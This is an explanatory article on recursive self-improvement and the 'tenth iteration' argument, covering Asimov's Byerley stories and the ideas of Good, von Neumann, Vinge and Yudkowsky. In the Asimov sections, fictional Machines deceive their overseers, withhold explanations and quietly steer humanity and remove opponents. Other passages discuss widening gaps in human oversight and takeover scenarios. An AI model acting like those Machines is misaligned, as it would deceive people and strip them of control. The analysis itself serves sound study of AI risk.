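# Recursive self-improvement and the "tenth iteration" argument, from Asimov to the takeoff debate

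## What is the tenth iteration argument?

The tenth iteration argument says that if people use a machine to design a better machine of its own kind, and keep repeating the step, they will eventually be unable to follow or check what the latest machine does, and may no longer be able to match it. The number ten comes from *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), in which a character explains that the computers running the world's economy came out of ten such rounds. "Tenth iteration argument" is a convenient label rather than an established term. Researchers discuss most of the same ideas under the names recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by this repeated redesign.

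An iteration is one step from a machine to the improved machine it helps to make. Suppose engineers build Machine 0 unaided and can explain every part of it. They use it to help design Machine 1, running calculations and testing variants that they would never have had time for. Machine 1 is a better design aid, so it contributes more to Machine 2, and the engineers do a little less of the work themselves. By Machine 10, they are in charge of a machine whose design depends on the work of ten earlier ones. They could use Machine 9 to explain Machine 10, but they did not fully understand Machine 9 either.

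### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument has five premises.

1. People can build a machine that does useful design work on machines of its own kind.
2. Its help yields a machine that is better at that work.
3. People, or the machines, can repeat the step many times.
4. Human understanding grows more slowly than the machines do.
5. People cannot close the distance by using the earlier machines.

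Two conclusions follow. The first is an understanding gap between what a machine does and what people can explain or check. The second is a capability gap between what a machine can do and what people, or a rival's machine, can do.

Premise 1 does not require a machine as intelligent as a person, whereas the best-known formal version of the reasoning starts from a system more intelligent than any human. The philosopher David Chalmers presents that version in *The Singularity* (2010), building on a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. He calls the starting system AI₁ and argues by induction that each AIₙ will create a significantly more intelligent AIₙ₊₁. He allows that the chain could begin with a much less intelligent system if that system could improve itself or design improved systems, but he thinks it far from obvious that such systems will exist.

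Premise 2 is about a single step and premise 3 is about the whole series, so premise 2 can be true while premise 3 is false, for instance if the first round uses up the easy improvements. To get from premise 2 to premise 3, Chalmers uses what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists three ways it might fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. The thesis only has to hold for as many steps as it takes to reach the level in question. Chalmers also adds the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. The word "can" gives premise 3 the same proviso, since people who are able to take a fifth step may decide against it.

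Premise 4 compares two rates, but the conclusion is about the size of a gap. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a related gap as the consequential capabilities of AI minus the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. This gap widens if the capabilities grow faster than the capacity for control. A widening gap does not by itself establish that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare, and a gap may be unsafe without widening. Sienicki and Sienicki add that neither quantity has an agreed scale, which is equally true of "understanding" in premise 4.

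Premise 5 is needed because people at step ten have help from nine earlier improved machines, which they have worked with for longer than the tenth. For the understanding gap, the premise is that those machines cannot explain or check the tenth well enough. For the capability gap, it is that people using those machines still cannot do what the tenth does.

The capability gap follows from premises 1, 2, 3 and 5, without premise 4. The understanding gap depends on premises 4 and 5, and premises 1 to 3 explain why it would keep widening.

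### One gap without the other

An understanding gap can open even when a machine is no more able than the people who use it. One of Asimov's characters denies that the computers are super-brains, since they excel only at collecting and analysing economic data, yet no human can check them. Volume can have the same effect. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rated code written by Claude as roughly equal in quality to code written by Anthropic's engineers, and reported that human review had become a bottleneck because so much more code was arriving. Engineers who could have written any page of it may still be unable to read it all.

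People can also fall behind a machine that isn't improving if their own abilities decline. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in it.

A capability gap can exist without an understanding gap only if the work is hard to do and easy to check. One of Anthropic's routine tests comes close to meeting that condition. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anyone can time the code and rerun the checks, so people can verify work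 they could not have matched in the same time, at least for what the checks cover.

Between rivals, a capability gap can even more easily exist without a gap in understanding. A company might fully understand a competitor's system and have nothing that can compete with it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects the loop to widen the capability gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind, and that expectation doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain either system.

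### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps design more capable AI, which then contributes more to designing the next system. The AI does not have to rewrite itself, and people may still do part of the work. Ord also uses the term broadly, applying it whether people do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and even when the gains quickly fizzle out.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology in history. Anthropic's June essay uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point. Four weeks earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had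 applied the term to Anthropic's report of early signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on the definition. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, wrote that a true case would in theory escape diminishing returns. Defining the term that way assumes an answer to the question of diminishing returns, which premise 3 leaves open.

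The inclusive sense covers three different arrangements. In one, a program rewrites itself. The strictest version is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first formally prove that the change is beneficial. In principle, its capability could rise a long way while every change came with a proof that others could check. Looser versions alter only the parts around an AI model. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts changes to an agent's tools, prompts, workflow or code as "recursive self-design", even if they leave the weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, unchanged.

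In another arrangement, a machine designs a successor, a separate system that replaces it. Ord writes this as AI₁ creating AI₂, which creates AI₃. The successor need not share any code with its designer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that may not look like design, in which AI selects or writes better training data for the next generation of models.

Finally, people may do the designing and use machines as tools. In Asimov's ten steps, mathematicians use each brain to calculate the next. Chan and colleagues note that computer chips are an older real example, because better chips run better chip-design software. They think AI may differ in how much the machine contributes. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up more of the research. Yampolskiy calls the work of a human-machine team "indirect" recursive improvement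 and observes that only the team's software improves, not its scientists.

The arrangement matters most for premise 4. Engineers who design each machine themselves learn something about it as they go, but a program that rewrites itself could go through several versions before anyone examined them.

In all three arrangements, an improvement counts as an iteration only if it feeds into the next one. The defining question in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use AI to write and test large numbers of programs and keep the best. They find better programs round after round, but their rules for proposing and judging candidates stay largely fixed, so the survey classes them as precursors. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes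 better products of research from a better research process.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two systems that show how much the distinction affects the count. In AIDE², an AI agent rewrote the code of a second agent that does research, and seven of its changes passed selection. The first agent never changed, so these were seven improvements but not seven iterations. Learned optimizers, which are small neural networks that adjust other networks during training, can also improve the system that does the improving. Researchers started them from random settings, let them train one another, and found that they sped up their own training as they got better.

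### What ten steps amount to

If each iteration raises ability by a fraction g, ten iterations multiply the starting level by (1 + g)¹⁰. A 10% gain per iteration gives about 2.6 times the starting level, while doubling at each iteration gives 1,024 times.

Gains can also shrink. Suppose the first step doubles ability and each later percentage gain is half the one before (100%, 50%, 25% and so on). After ten steps, ability is about 4.8 times its starting level (2 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 …), and the first three steps alone bring it to 3.75 times. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with smaller gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. If that series continues for ten steps, the last machine is only about 21% above the starting point.

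| Gain per step | After 1 step | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.1 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| 100% every time | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 100%, then half the previous gain | 2 | 3.75 | 4.48 | 4.76 | 4.77 |
| 10%, then half the previous gain | 1.1 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

*Ability as a multiple of the starting level.*

In the two shrinking series, extra iterations soon make almost no difference. Yampolskiy gives an example of a real software loop that follows the same pattern. If programmers run a code-optimizing program on its own source code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3% (his percentages are illustrative), and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

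The same calculation can also show how many steps it takes to reach a target. Chalmers suggests that one could define superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Starting at the human level, doubling passes that mark on the seventh step and gains of 10% pass it on the forty-ninth, while the two series with shrinking gains never reach it.

The argument assumes a scale on which "twice as able" means something. Chalmers concedes that an argument of this form can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. The same ten doublings are a thousandfold rise on an ordinary scale and ten equal steps on a logarithmic one. The loop also depends on growth in design ability, while people usually worry about a gap in some other ability, such as science or weapons. Chalmers treats the link between design ability and each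 other ability as a separate question.

The number of iterations by itself therefore doesn't determine the size of the capability gap or how long the iterations take. It is an even worse guide to the understanding gap, because a team that can barely follow Machine 0 may no longer understand its successors after the first 10% gain.

The argument depends on its premises, and different evidence bears on each. Premise 1 can be tested by looking at how much AI research AI does now. Premise 2 depends on whether better models speed up development of the next ones enough for the loop to sustain itself. Premise 3 depends on whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and on how long an iteration takes. Whether people can still understand and check the later machines bears on premise 4, and also on premise 5 where the check relies on older machines. Premise 5 also bears on the capability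 gap, where the question is whether rivals and institutions can catch up with a leader. Forecasts of how fast the change would be combine premises 2 and 3 and put dates on them.

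## What did Asimov write in "Evidence" and its sequel?

The ten steps come from "The Evitable Conflict", which appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and closes *I, Robot*. It is a sequel to "Evidence", from the magazine's September 1946 issue. Both stories center on the politician Stephen Byerley, and in both, people fail to check a machine. Only the later story has machines that help people design better machines.

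### "Evidence"

Byerley is a district attorney running for mayor while the law forbids the use of robots on Earth. Francis Quinn, a political operator who wants to stop him, says that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep, and concludes that he is a robot. Quinn takes the charge to U.S. Robots, the only company that makes the positronic brains that control Asimov's robots. Alfred Lanning, the company's former head of research, visits Byerley with Susan Calvin, its "robopsychologist", who studies how robots behave.

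No test settles whether Byerley is a robot. Calvin hands him an apple and he takes a bite, but she points out that anyone able to build such a convincing robot would also have given it a way to eat. One of Quinn's men secretly X-rays him, but Byerley is wearing a shield that spoils the photograph. He says he is defending his right to privacy.

That leaves Byerley's behaviour, which can be checked against the Three Laws of Robotics that every positronic brain obeys. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Calvin explains that breaking a Law would prove Byerley human, but keeping them all would not prove him a robot, because he might just be a very good man.

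At a public speech a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley knocks him down. Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and Byerley wins the election. In the last scene she tells him that a robot could strike a man without breaking the First Law if the man were another robot. Quinn had theorized that the real Byerley, crippled in a car accident, had built the candidate and stayed out of sight. Calvin remarks that if he had built one robot, he could have built another.

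Nobody in "Evidence" uses a machine to design a better one. The second robot is the closest thing in the story to an iteration, but the same man would have built both robots, using brains he had somehow obtained. Calvin calls the second job very simple compared with the first.

Near the end of "Evidence", Calvin says a robot would make the best possible civil executive. Byerley objects that the positronic brain "has never equaled the complexities of the human brain", and she replies that a robot would have advisers, as human rulers do. Byerley may be a robot himself, so he could be hiding what such brains can do, but nothing else in the story contradicts him.

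Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's fiction as thought experiments about engineering. He takes from "Evidence" that behaviour alone cannot expose a robot whose Laws make it act like a good person. A clear X-ray would have settled the question, but a shield and a point of law prevented one, so the difficulty was access rather than complexity. In the sequel, the experts have full access to the machine and still can't check it.

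### From Byerley to the Machines

In *I, Robot*, a journalist's interview with the elderly Calvin links the stories. After "Evidence", she tells him that Byerley rose from mayor to Regional Co-ordinator and became the first World Co-ordinator in 2044, though by then the Machines were running the world anyway. She thinks Byerley was a robot, but he had himself atomized when he died, so nobody will ever know.

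The Machines are four giant computers with positronic brains. They direct the economy, one for each of the Regions that have replaced nations. Calvin insists that they are robots too, bound by the First Law. She has already told the journalist that the first of them was the Brain, a computer from an earlier story in the book.

In the book's introduction, Calvin learns as a graduate student between 2003 and 2008 to design positronic brains on paper and predict their responses accurately. "The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052, when she is almost seventy. Within her working life, the most important of these brains have become too complicated for anyone to check.

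### The ten steps

Byerley, now in his second term as World Co-ordinator, asks Calvin about some small economic failures. A steel company has produced 20,000 long tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing too little, and a food plant in China is laying off workers. Such errors should not happen under the Machines, which have ended war, famine and unemployment. Byerley fears that war could return if the Machines are failing.

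Byerley has already asked Vincent Silver, the director of research at U.S. Robots, to have the Machines checked. Silver told him that no human could do it, and Byerley repeats Silver's explanation to Calvin. A team of mathematicians spends several years calculating a positronic brain that can do similar calculations. They use that brain to calculate a more complicated one, then use the new brain to calculate one more complicated still, and so on. The Machines are "the result of ten such steps".

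Asimov gives this account secondhand. Silver never appears in the story, and Byerley, who has no training in robotics, says he hopes he has understood Silver properly. It isn't clear whether the ten include the first brain, which the mathematicians calculated without the help of an earlier one.

Asimov also doesn't say that the steps got faster. The only duration he gives is the "several years" for the first calculation. His dates are consistent with a steady pace. U.S. Robots starts business in 1982, and by 2052 the Machines have been working in earnest for about a decade. That leaves about 60 years, enough for ten steps of six years each.

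Calvin answers that the research directors before Silver had no such problem. She says that perhaps roboticists should all die now, "since we can no longer understand our own creations".

The other ways of checking failed as well. Byerley had the steel data fed back into the Machine, together with its original answer and what had happened, and asked it to account for the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver suggested that either the Machine had too little data, which he thought unlikely, or the First Law prevented it from admitting that it could give an answer that might harm people.

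Calvin's own method is to work out how the Three Laws conflict in a robot's behaviour, but the Machines are so specialised that she learns almost nothing this way. Comparing the four Machines would not help much either. Each assumes that the other three are right, so an error in one spreads to all of them.

People can still compare results with what they expected, and Byerley noticed the trouble this way. The official in charge of the Eastern Region tells him that waste over the past year came to less than a tenth of one percent of output. Byerley remembers it being nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. The official blames the growth of the Region's yeast industry, which feeds much of its population and is now twenty times its old size. Byerley can see from the numbers that something has changed, but not whether the cause is a fault, bad data, disobedience or intent.

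### Mackenzie's cotton buyers

Byerley visits all four Regions to find out whether people are to blame. The officials he meets are much less worried than he is. Lincoln Ngoma, of the Tropic Region, calls the Machine a labour-saving device that his Region could do without, though perhaps less well or less quickly.

Hiram Mackenzie, of the Northern Region, knows more robotics than the others and makes a better case. He first rules out false data. The Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit its other data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. A false figure could get through only as part of a consistent set of data that was subtly wrong throughout, which he thinks people could hardly construct.

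But Mackenzie also warns Byerley against assuming that the Machine knows everything, giving the example of cotton buyers. A buyer pulls a tuft from a bale, feels it, teases it apart, perhaps touches it with his tongue, and assigns the cotton to one of about a dozen classes. No textile chemist knows exactly what the buyer is testing, and the buyer can't explain his judgement, so there is nothing to feed into the Machine. Mackenzie sees the Machine as only a tool that takes over some of the work of calculation and interpretation, while people still have to discover new data and think of new concepts.

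The cotton example is dated. Mackenzie assumes that someone must specify the measurements before a machine can use them, but a neural network can learn to classify samples from examples that experts have labelled. His broader point could still be right, since a machine can be powerful at calculation and depend on people for other things. But that point doesn't answer Silver, because the Machine's inability to grade cotton doesn't help anyone check its decisions about steel.

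The example also shows that people, like machines, can make decisions nobody can explain. The cotton trade sets prices by the judgement of buyers who cannot give their reasons. A bad Machine could do far more harm than a bad buyer, though, because it could ruin the economy of a quarter of the world rather than spoil a purchase.

### Calvin's inference

Back in New York, Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. Some of its members held posts at the steel company, at the firm that ran the mercury mine and on the canal. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to destroy public confidence in them, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

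Calvin says it won't work, because the Machines can correct for disobedience. When an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine learns how far and in what direction he tends to stray. It can then bias its next instructions so that his disobedience produces the intended result, which would mean the failures are deliberate.

She explains the motive through the First Law. The Machines work for everyone, so for them the Law becomes a duty not to harm humanity. Humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves by easing their opponents out of positions of power with as little injury as possible. A member of the Society who owns an iodine plant loses it to a more efficient competitor and ends up as an engineer in the new plant, with less pay and responsibility.

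On this reading, the Machine's reply about the steel was a refusal. The Machine had an explanation, but giving it would have hurt people by showing them that they no longer controlled their future. Calvin thinks the Machines are now steering humanity towards whatever way of life would be best for it. That might be a farming society or a caste system, and only the Machines know which. Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin replies that people never had control, since economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war decided their future.

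Calvin admits that she is guessing, based on a lifetime's work with robots. Both her theory and Byerley's fit the failures, and because the Machines allow for disobedience in advance and won't explain themselves, the two have very little evidence to tell the theories apart. Calvin makes one prediction they could test, that any attempt to ban the Society will keep running into trouble, but the story ends before Byerley tries.

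### How far the story goes

Silver says that no human can check the Machines, and Byerley says that in handling data they "have progressed beyond the possibility of detailed human control". Both statements are about the understanding gap, and the ten steps explain how it arose.

The Machines rule because people put them in charge of the economy and generally do what they advise, not because of the ten steps. A single computer that its designers fully understood could steer humanity in the same way if it had the same authority and interpretation of the First Law, but its designers would be able to find out that it was doing so.

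Asimov is less clear about how intelligent the Machines are. An online guide, COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, calls them "super-intelligent robots", but Byerley denies that they are super-brains and says they are superior only at analysing data. The ending gives the guide's phrase some support. If Calvin is right, the Machines can predict how individual executives will disobey and judge which kind of civilisation would suit humanity best. That is hard to reconcile with Byerley's description, and Asimov does not resolve the conflict.

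Asimov also leaves out two ideas that later writers put at the centre of the argument: that the steps speed up, and that the machines begin them themselves. No character mentions an eleventh step.

Of the five premises, the story assumes the first three and presents the failure of human understanding as the result. It barely touches premise 5, that people cannot close the gap by using earlier machines. Silver says only that no *human* could check the Machines. No character suggests having the ninth brain check them or explains why that would fail.

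Calvin's calm at the end depends on the further assumption that the First Law has survived all ten steps. She says in "Evidence" that nobody can build a positronic brain without the Laws, but in the sequel nobody can inspect the brains to confirm that the Laws are still there in the same form. If her theory is correct, the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity instead of the individual human being, and no person decided that they should.

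### Computers that build their successors

Asimov did write about machines that take over all of the design work, in *The Last Question* (1956), which follows a line of computers over trillions of years. It begins in 2061 with Multivac, which covers miles and has grown beyond any one person's full understanding. Multivac adjusts and corrects itself because people could not do so quickly or well enough. Its attendants feed in data, put questions into a suitable form and translate the answers.

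Much later in the story, people have long had no part in making the computers, and each Universal AC (the letters originally stood for "automatic computer") designs and builds its own successor. A character who asks how the computer can be so small learns that most of it is in hyperspace, in a form nobody can imagine. Questions about the size and nature of its descendant, the Cosmic AC, no longer mean anything in terms people can understand.

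The loop now runs without people, but slowly. Each Universal AC spends a million years or more collecting the data it needs to design the next. Asimov therefore imagined a complete loss of human understanding without anything like an intelligence explosion. Even as the computers improve, one question remains unsolved for an extremely long time. People keep asking whether the running-down of the universe can be reversed, and from Multivac to the Cosmic AC, the computers answer that the data are insufficient.

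Good (1966) mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to build its replacement because it would lose its job. Asimov gives the Universal AC less reason to refuse, since its successor absorbs its data and individuality.

Asimov returned to the idea of robots as designers in "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him". According to Asimov Reviews, people create robots to design the robots' own future. The robots respond by designing models that don't look human and by starting to question what counts as "mankind". Calvin's Machines had already reinterpreted the First Law to protect humanity in general, and these robots go further by reconsidering who is human.

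### Reception

Critics have paid more attention to the political ideas in "The Evitable Conflict" than to its plot. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* calls it "almost a dramatized essay rather than a story" and says its ideas are unusually clear for that reason. The description suits the long conversations about history and economics, but the ten steps take up only a few sentences, and the conclusion about who is steering humanity rests on Calvin's guess.

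In *Fantastyka i futurologia*, a two-volume study of science fiction, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the story's central theme as valuable both for thinking about the future and on empirical grounds. His praise stands out because, as the Polish article *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa* notes, the study paints a very unfavourable picture of American science fiction.

People still use the story to introduce worries about AI. Deseret News (2026) opened a magazine article on Asimov with it, saying that the Machines "are starting to glitch", as they seem to Byerley before Calvin offers her theory. The article adds that real machines could do little at the time, and that the first AI program that let people play checkers against a computer was still a year away.

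By 1993, part of Silver's problem had reached ordinary offices, though the systems there had not come out of ten rounds of machine-aided design. Clarke observed that year that data-processing systems had become so embedded in organisations that they limited how far operating staff could question a computer's decisions.

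## How did the idea become an argument about real machines?

Magazine writers wrote about machines that designed their own successors about twenty years before Asimov described his ten steps. Once electronic computers existed, mathematicians began to claim that real machines could do the same. In the best-known version of the argument, I. J. Good assumed a much more capable first machine than Asimov did.

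### Fiction before Asimov

In "Automata", which *Weird Tales* published in 1929, S. Fowler Wright imagined machines that design their own offspring and no longer need people to service them. The machines take over and humanity dies out. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such stories, explains that Wright reached this future by extrapolating from the accelerating technological change of his day.

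*The Last Evolution* (1932), by John W. Campbell, comes closer to the tenth iteration argument. (Campbell later edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, where both of Asimov's Byerley stories appeared.) In the year 2538, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive with a beam that kills every living thing. The scientific machines spend a day building a new brain, F-1, and load it with everything people and machines have learned. F-1 asks a human scientist, Roal, what he is thinking, works through his half-formed idea about hydrogen, and immediately builds F-2, wrecking its own generators. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing, because the new type is better.

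F-2 then builds a being of pure force, another idea Roal had hinted at. F-2 tries to read the being's mind and can't. The being attacks, and F-2 destroys it with a beam from the power plant that made it. A second attempt produces a friendly being that drives the invaders away, but by then only two people are alive.

In Campbell's story, the machines take the steps themselves and take them quickly. Both ideas are missing from "The Evitable Conflict". The story also shows how premise 5 could hold, since F-2 built the being of force but cannot check it. F-2 survives its first attempt because it has the stronger weapon, and it has no evident way of knowing that the second will turn out better.

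Three years later, in Campbell's "The Machine", a humanlike race builds a thinking machine and explicitly assigns it to make better versions of itself. The improved machine meets all their needs so well that they lose the ability to look after themselves, and it leaves the planet for their sake.

### Von Neumann's threshold

One objection to all these stories is that machines seem bound to make things simpler than themselves, as a machine tool does when it cuts parts. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could copy itself and, over many generations, evolve into more complex forms, as living things have.

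John von Neumann imagined an automaton in a container full of floating parts that it could pick up and assemble. He concluded that it would need machinery and a tape describing that machinery to reproduce. The machinery would follow the description to build a copy, so changing the description would change what it built.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes the conclusion von Neumann drew from this, that an automaton below a "critical size" can make only automata simpler than itself. Above that size, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. By complexity he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, rather than how many parts it has. He offered no way to measure it and no figure for the critical size, though he was sure the threshold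 had to do with self-reproduction.

If von Neumann was right, no general law prevents a machine from making a more complex one. That removes an objection to premise 2 but doesn't show that the premise is true. An automaton above the threshold still needs a way to find improvements. Evolution finds them by trying enormous numbers of variants, whereas the tenth iteration argument depends on a machine that can design them.

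### Good's 1959 lecture

Good described such a machine in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of the lecture is about the brain and perceptrons, the simple artificial neural networks of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good supposes that somebody builds a "good enough" machine for perhaps $100 million and puts it to work designing a better one. He says that an "explosion" will then clearly occur and that people will hand every problem of science and technology over to machines.

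He thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so people would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

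He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone managed it within a century. That meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

Earlier in the lecture, Good gives a definition of learning that fits the loop well, though he doesn't connect the two. He says a system learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. He calls the method it uses to make those changes a procedure of "type II", which the system can also learn to improve, "and so on". Decades later, Yampolskiy defined recursive self-improvement in much the same way, as a system getting better at getting better.

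### The ultraintelligent machine

Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he finished in 1964 and later writers date to 1965 or 1966. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He cites three earlier publications in support, all his own, and remarks that people seldom make this point outside science fiction.

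Good's inference is less secure than "unquestionably" suggests. By definition, the machine is a better designer than any one person, but Good expected building it to take many people and a very large sum of money. A machine could outdo each member of the project and still be unable to improve on what they had achieved together. Running many copies of the machine might solve this problem, but Good doesn't discuss that possibility.

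Even if the machine can design a better one, that is only one step. Ord observes that Good left the repetition of this step implicit. An explosion also requires the gains to stay large, an assumption Chalmers later made explicit in his proportionality thesis.

A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual task has already left people far behind, so that conclusion doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Further steps would only widen the gap. Almost all the difficulty therefore lies in building the first ultraintelligent machine.

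Asimov's first brain is a calculating tool that only has to be good enough to help mathematicians with the next one. Any capability gap comes from repeating that step. Good's 1959 version is closer to this than his 1965 version, because a machine that is "good enough" to design a better machine doesn't have to surpass people at everything else.

In 1962 the computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for this, although his case for a rapid passage beyond the human level depends heavily on it.

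Until then, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person imagination. He predicted that the results of such partnerships by about 1980 would attract large grants. This stage resembles Asimov's early steps, but Good treats it as preparation for the loop rather than part of it.

### The docile machine

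In his most famous sentence, Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote him usually leave out this proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence, where he says human survival depends on building such a machine early. Yampolskiy, for example, ends his quotation just before the proviso.

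Without those two passages, it is hard to tell that Good was arguing for building the machine and thought the outcome uncertain. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might also make people redundant.

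The proviso relies on the machine for advice on how to control it, but people would have to judge that advice without being able to work out the answer themselves. They could reasonably trust the advice if they had already given the machine the aim of serving human beings, as Good recommended in 1959, but otherwise it might be worthless or even harmful. Good offers no method for giving a machine this aim or for checking that the attempt succeeded.

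Good also expected a gap in people's understanding of these machines. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and that his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. But ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he saw no way to guess what principles they would use. He thought he might lose his understanding as soon as machines took over the designing, whereas people in Asimov's story lose theirs somewhere in the course of ten steps.

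### Vinge and Yudkowsky

Others soon made similar predictions from weaker assumptions. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". Minsky did not require the programs to surpass people at everything first. By 1985 Ray Solomonoff had modeled the self-improvement loop mathematically.

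The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made speed the central worry in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). According to the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall in *Self-improving AI* (2007), Vinge feared that a self-improving AI could emerge too quickly for people to guide or control it. Good had also foreseen a very short transition, but he thought the right research could lengthen it. If Vinge was right, people would have to settle the machine's aims beforehand, because they would have no time to correct them later.

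"Singularity" has since become a common name for the subject. Ord warns that futurists use it for various turning points in technology, whereas in a mathematical model it means that some quantity approaches infinity by a fixed date. A change could be too fast for people to control even if no quantity came close to growing that way.

Ord credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with coining the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001. Yudkowsky used it in connection with "seed AI", a starting program meant to grow more capable by improving itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, his account required the program to increase its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task.

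Yudkowsky also supplied terms for the difference, which Yampolskiy reports. In "non-recursive optimization", one part of a system improves another. In a "cascade", one development leads to another. A "cycle" is a cascade that can repeat, because the last improvement helps the process that produced the first. Asimov's ten brains form a cycle, since each one improves the calculation of the next.

A seed AI only has to start out good enough at improving itself to keep going. This is a much lower requirement than Good's ultraintelligence, though still an unproven one. Yampolskiy cites critics who think even this would take more than human ability, so the seed would need from the start the intelligence it was supposed to develop. Yudkowsky later argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one such system could outpace the rest of the world.

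### The bootstrap fallacy

Computer scientists had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century by then, but the programs repeatedly stopped improving. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the meeting that launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement among seven topics for study. Hall describes the efforts that followed as consistent failures. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside the area their designers had defined, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

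Hall thinks two programs by Douglas Lenat came closest. AM searched for new mathematical concepts, and its successor, Eurisko, also searched for better rules to guide its search. Both seemed to work well at first but then, as researchers came to put it, "ran out of steam". Programs that evolve other programs by mutation and selection stop improving in a similar way.

Many researchers concluded from this record that it is a mistake to believe a machine can improve itself without limit, and they called this mistake the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agrees with them about many particular programs but asks whether the same is true of all possible programs.

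The sceptics also argued on theoretical grounds that every learning system needs some built-in bias about which patterns to look for. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one leaves the system with too much to search. If so, any system that learns fast enough to be useful will also be limited in what it can learn.

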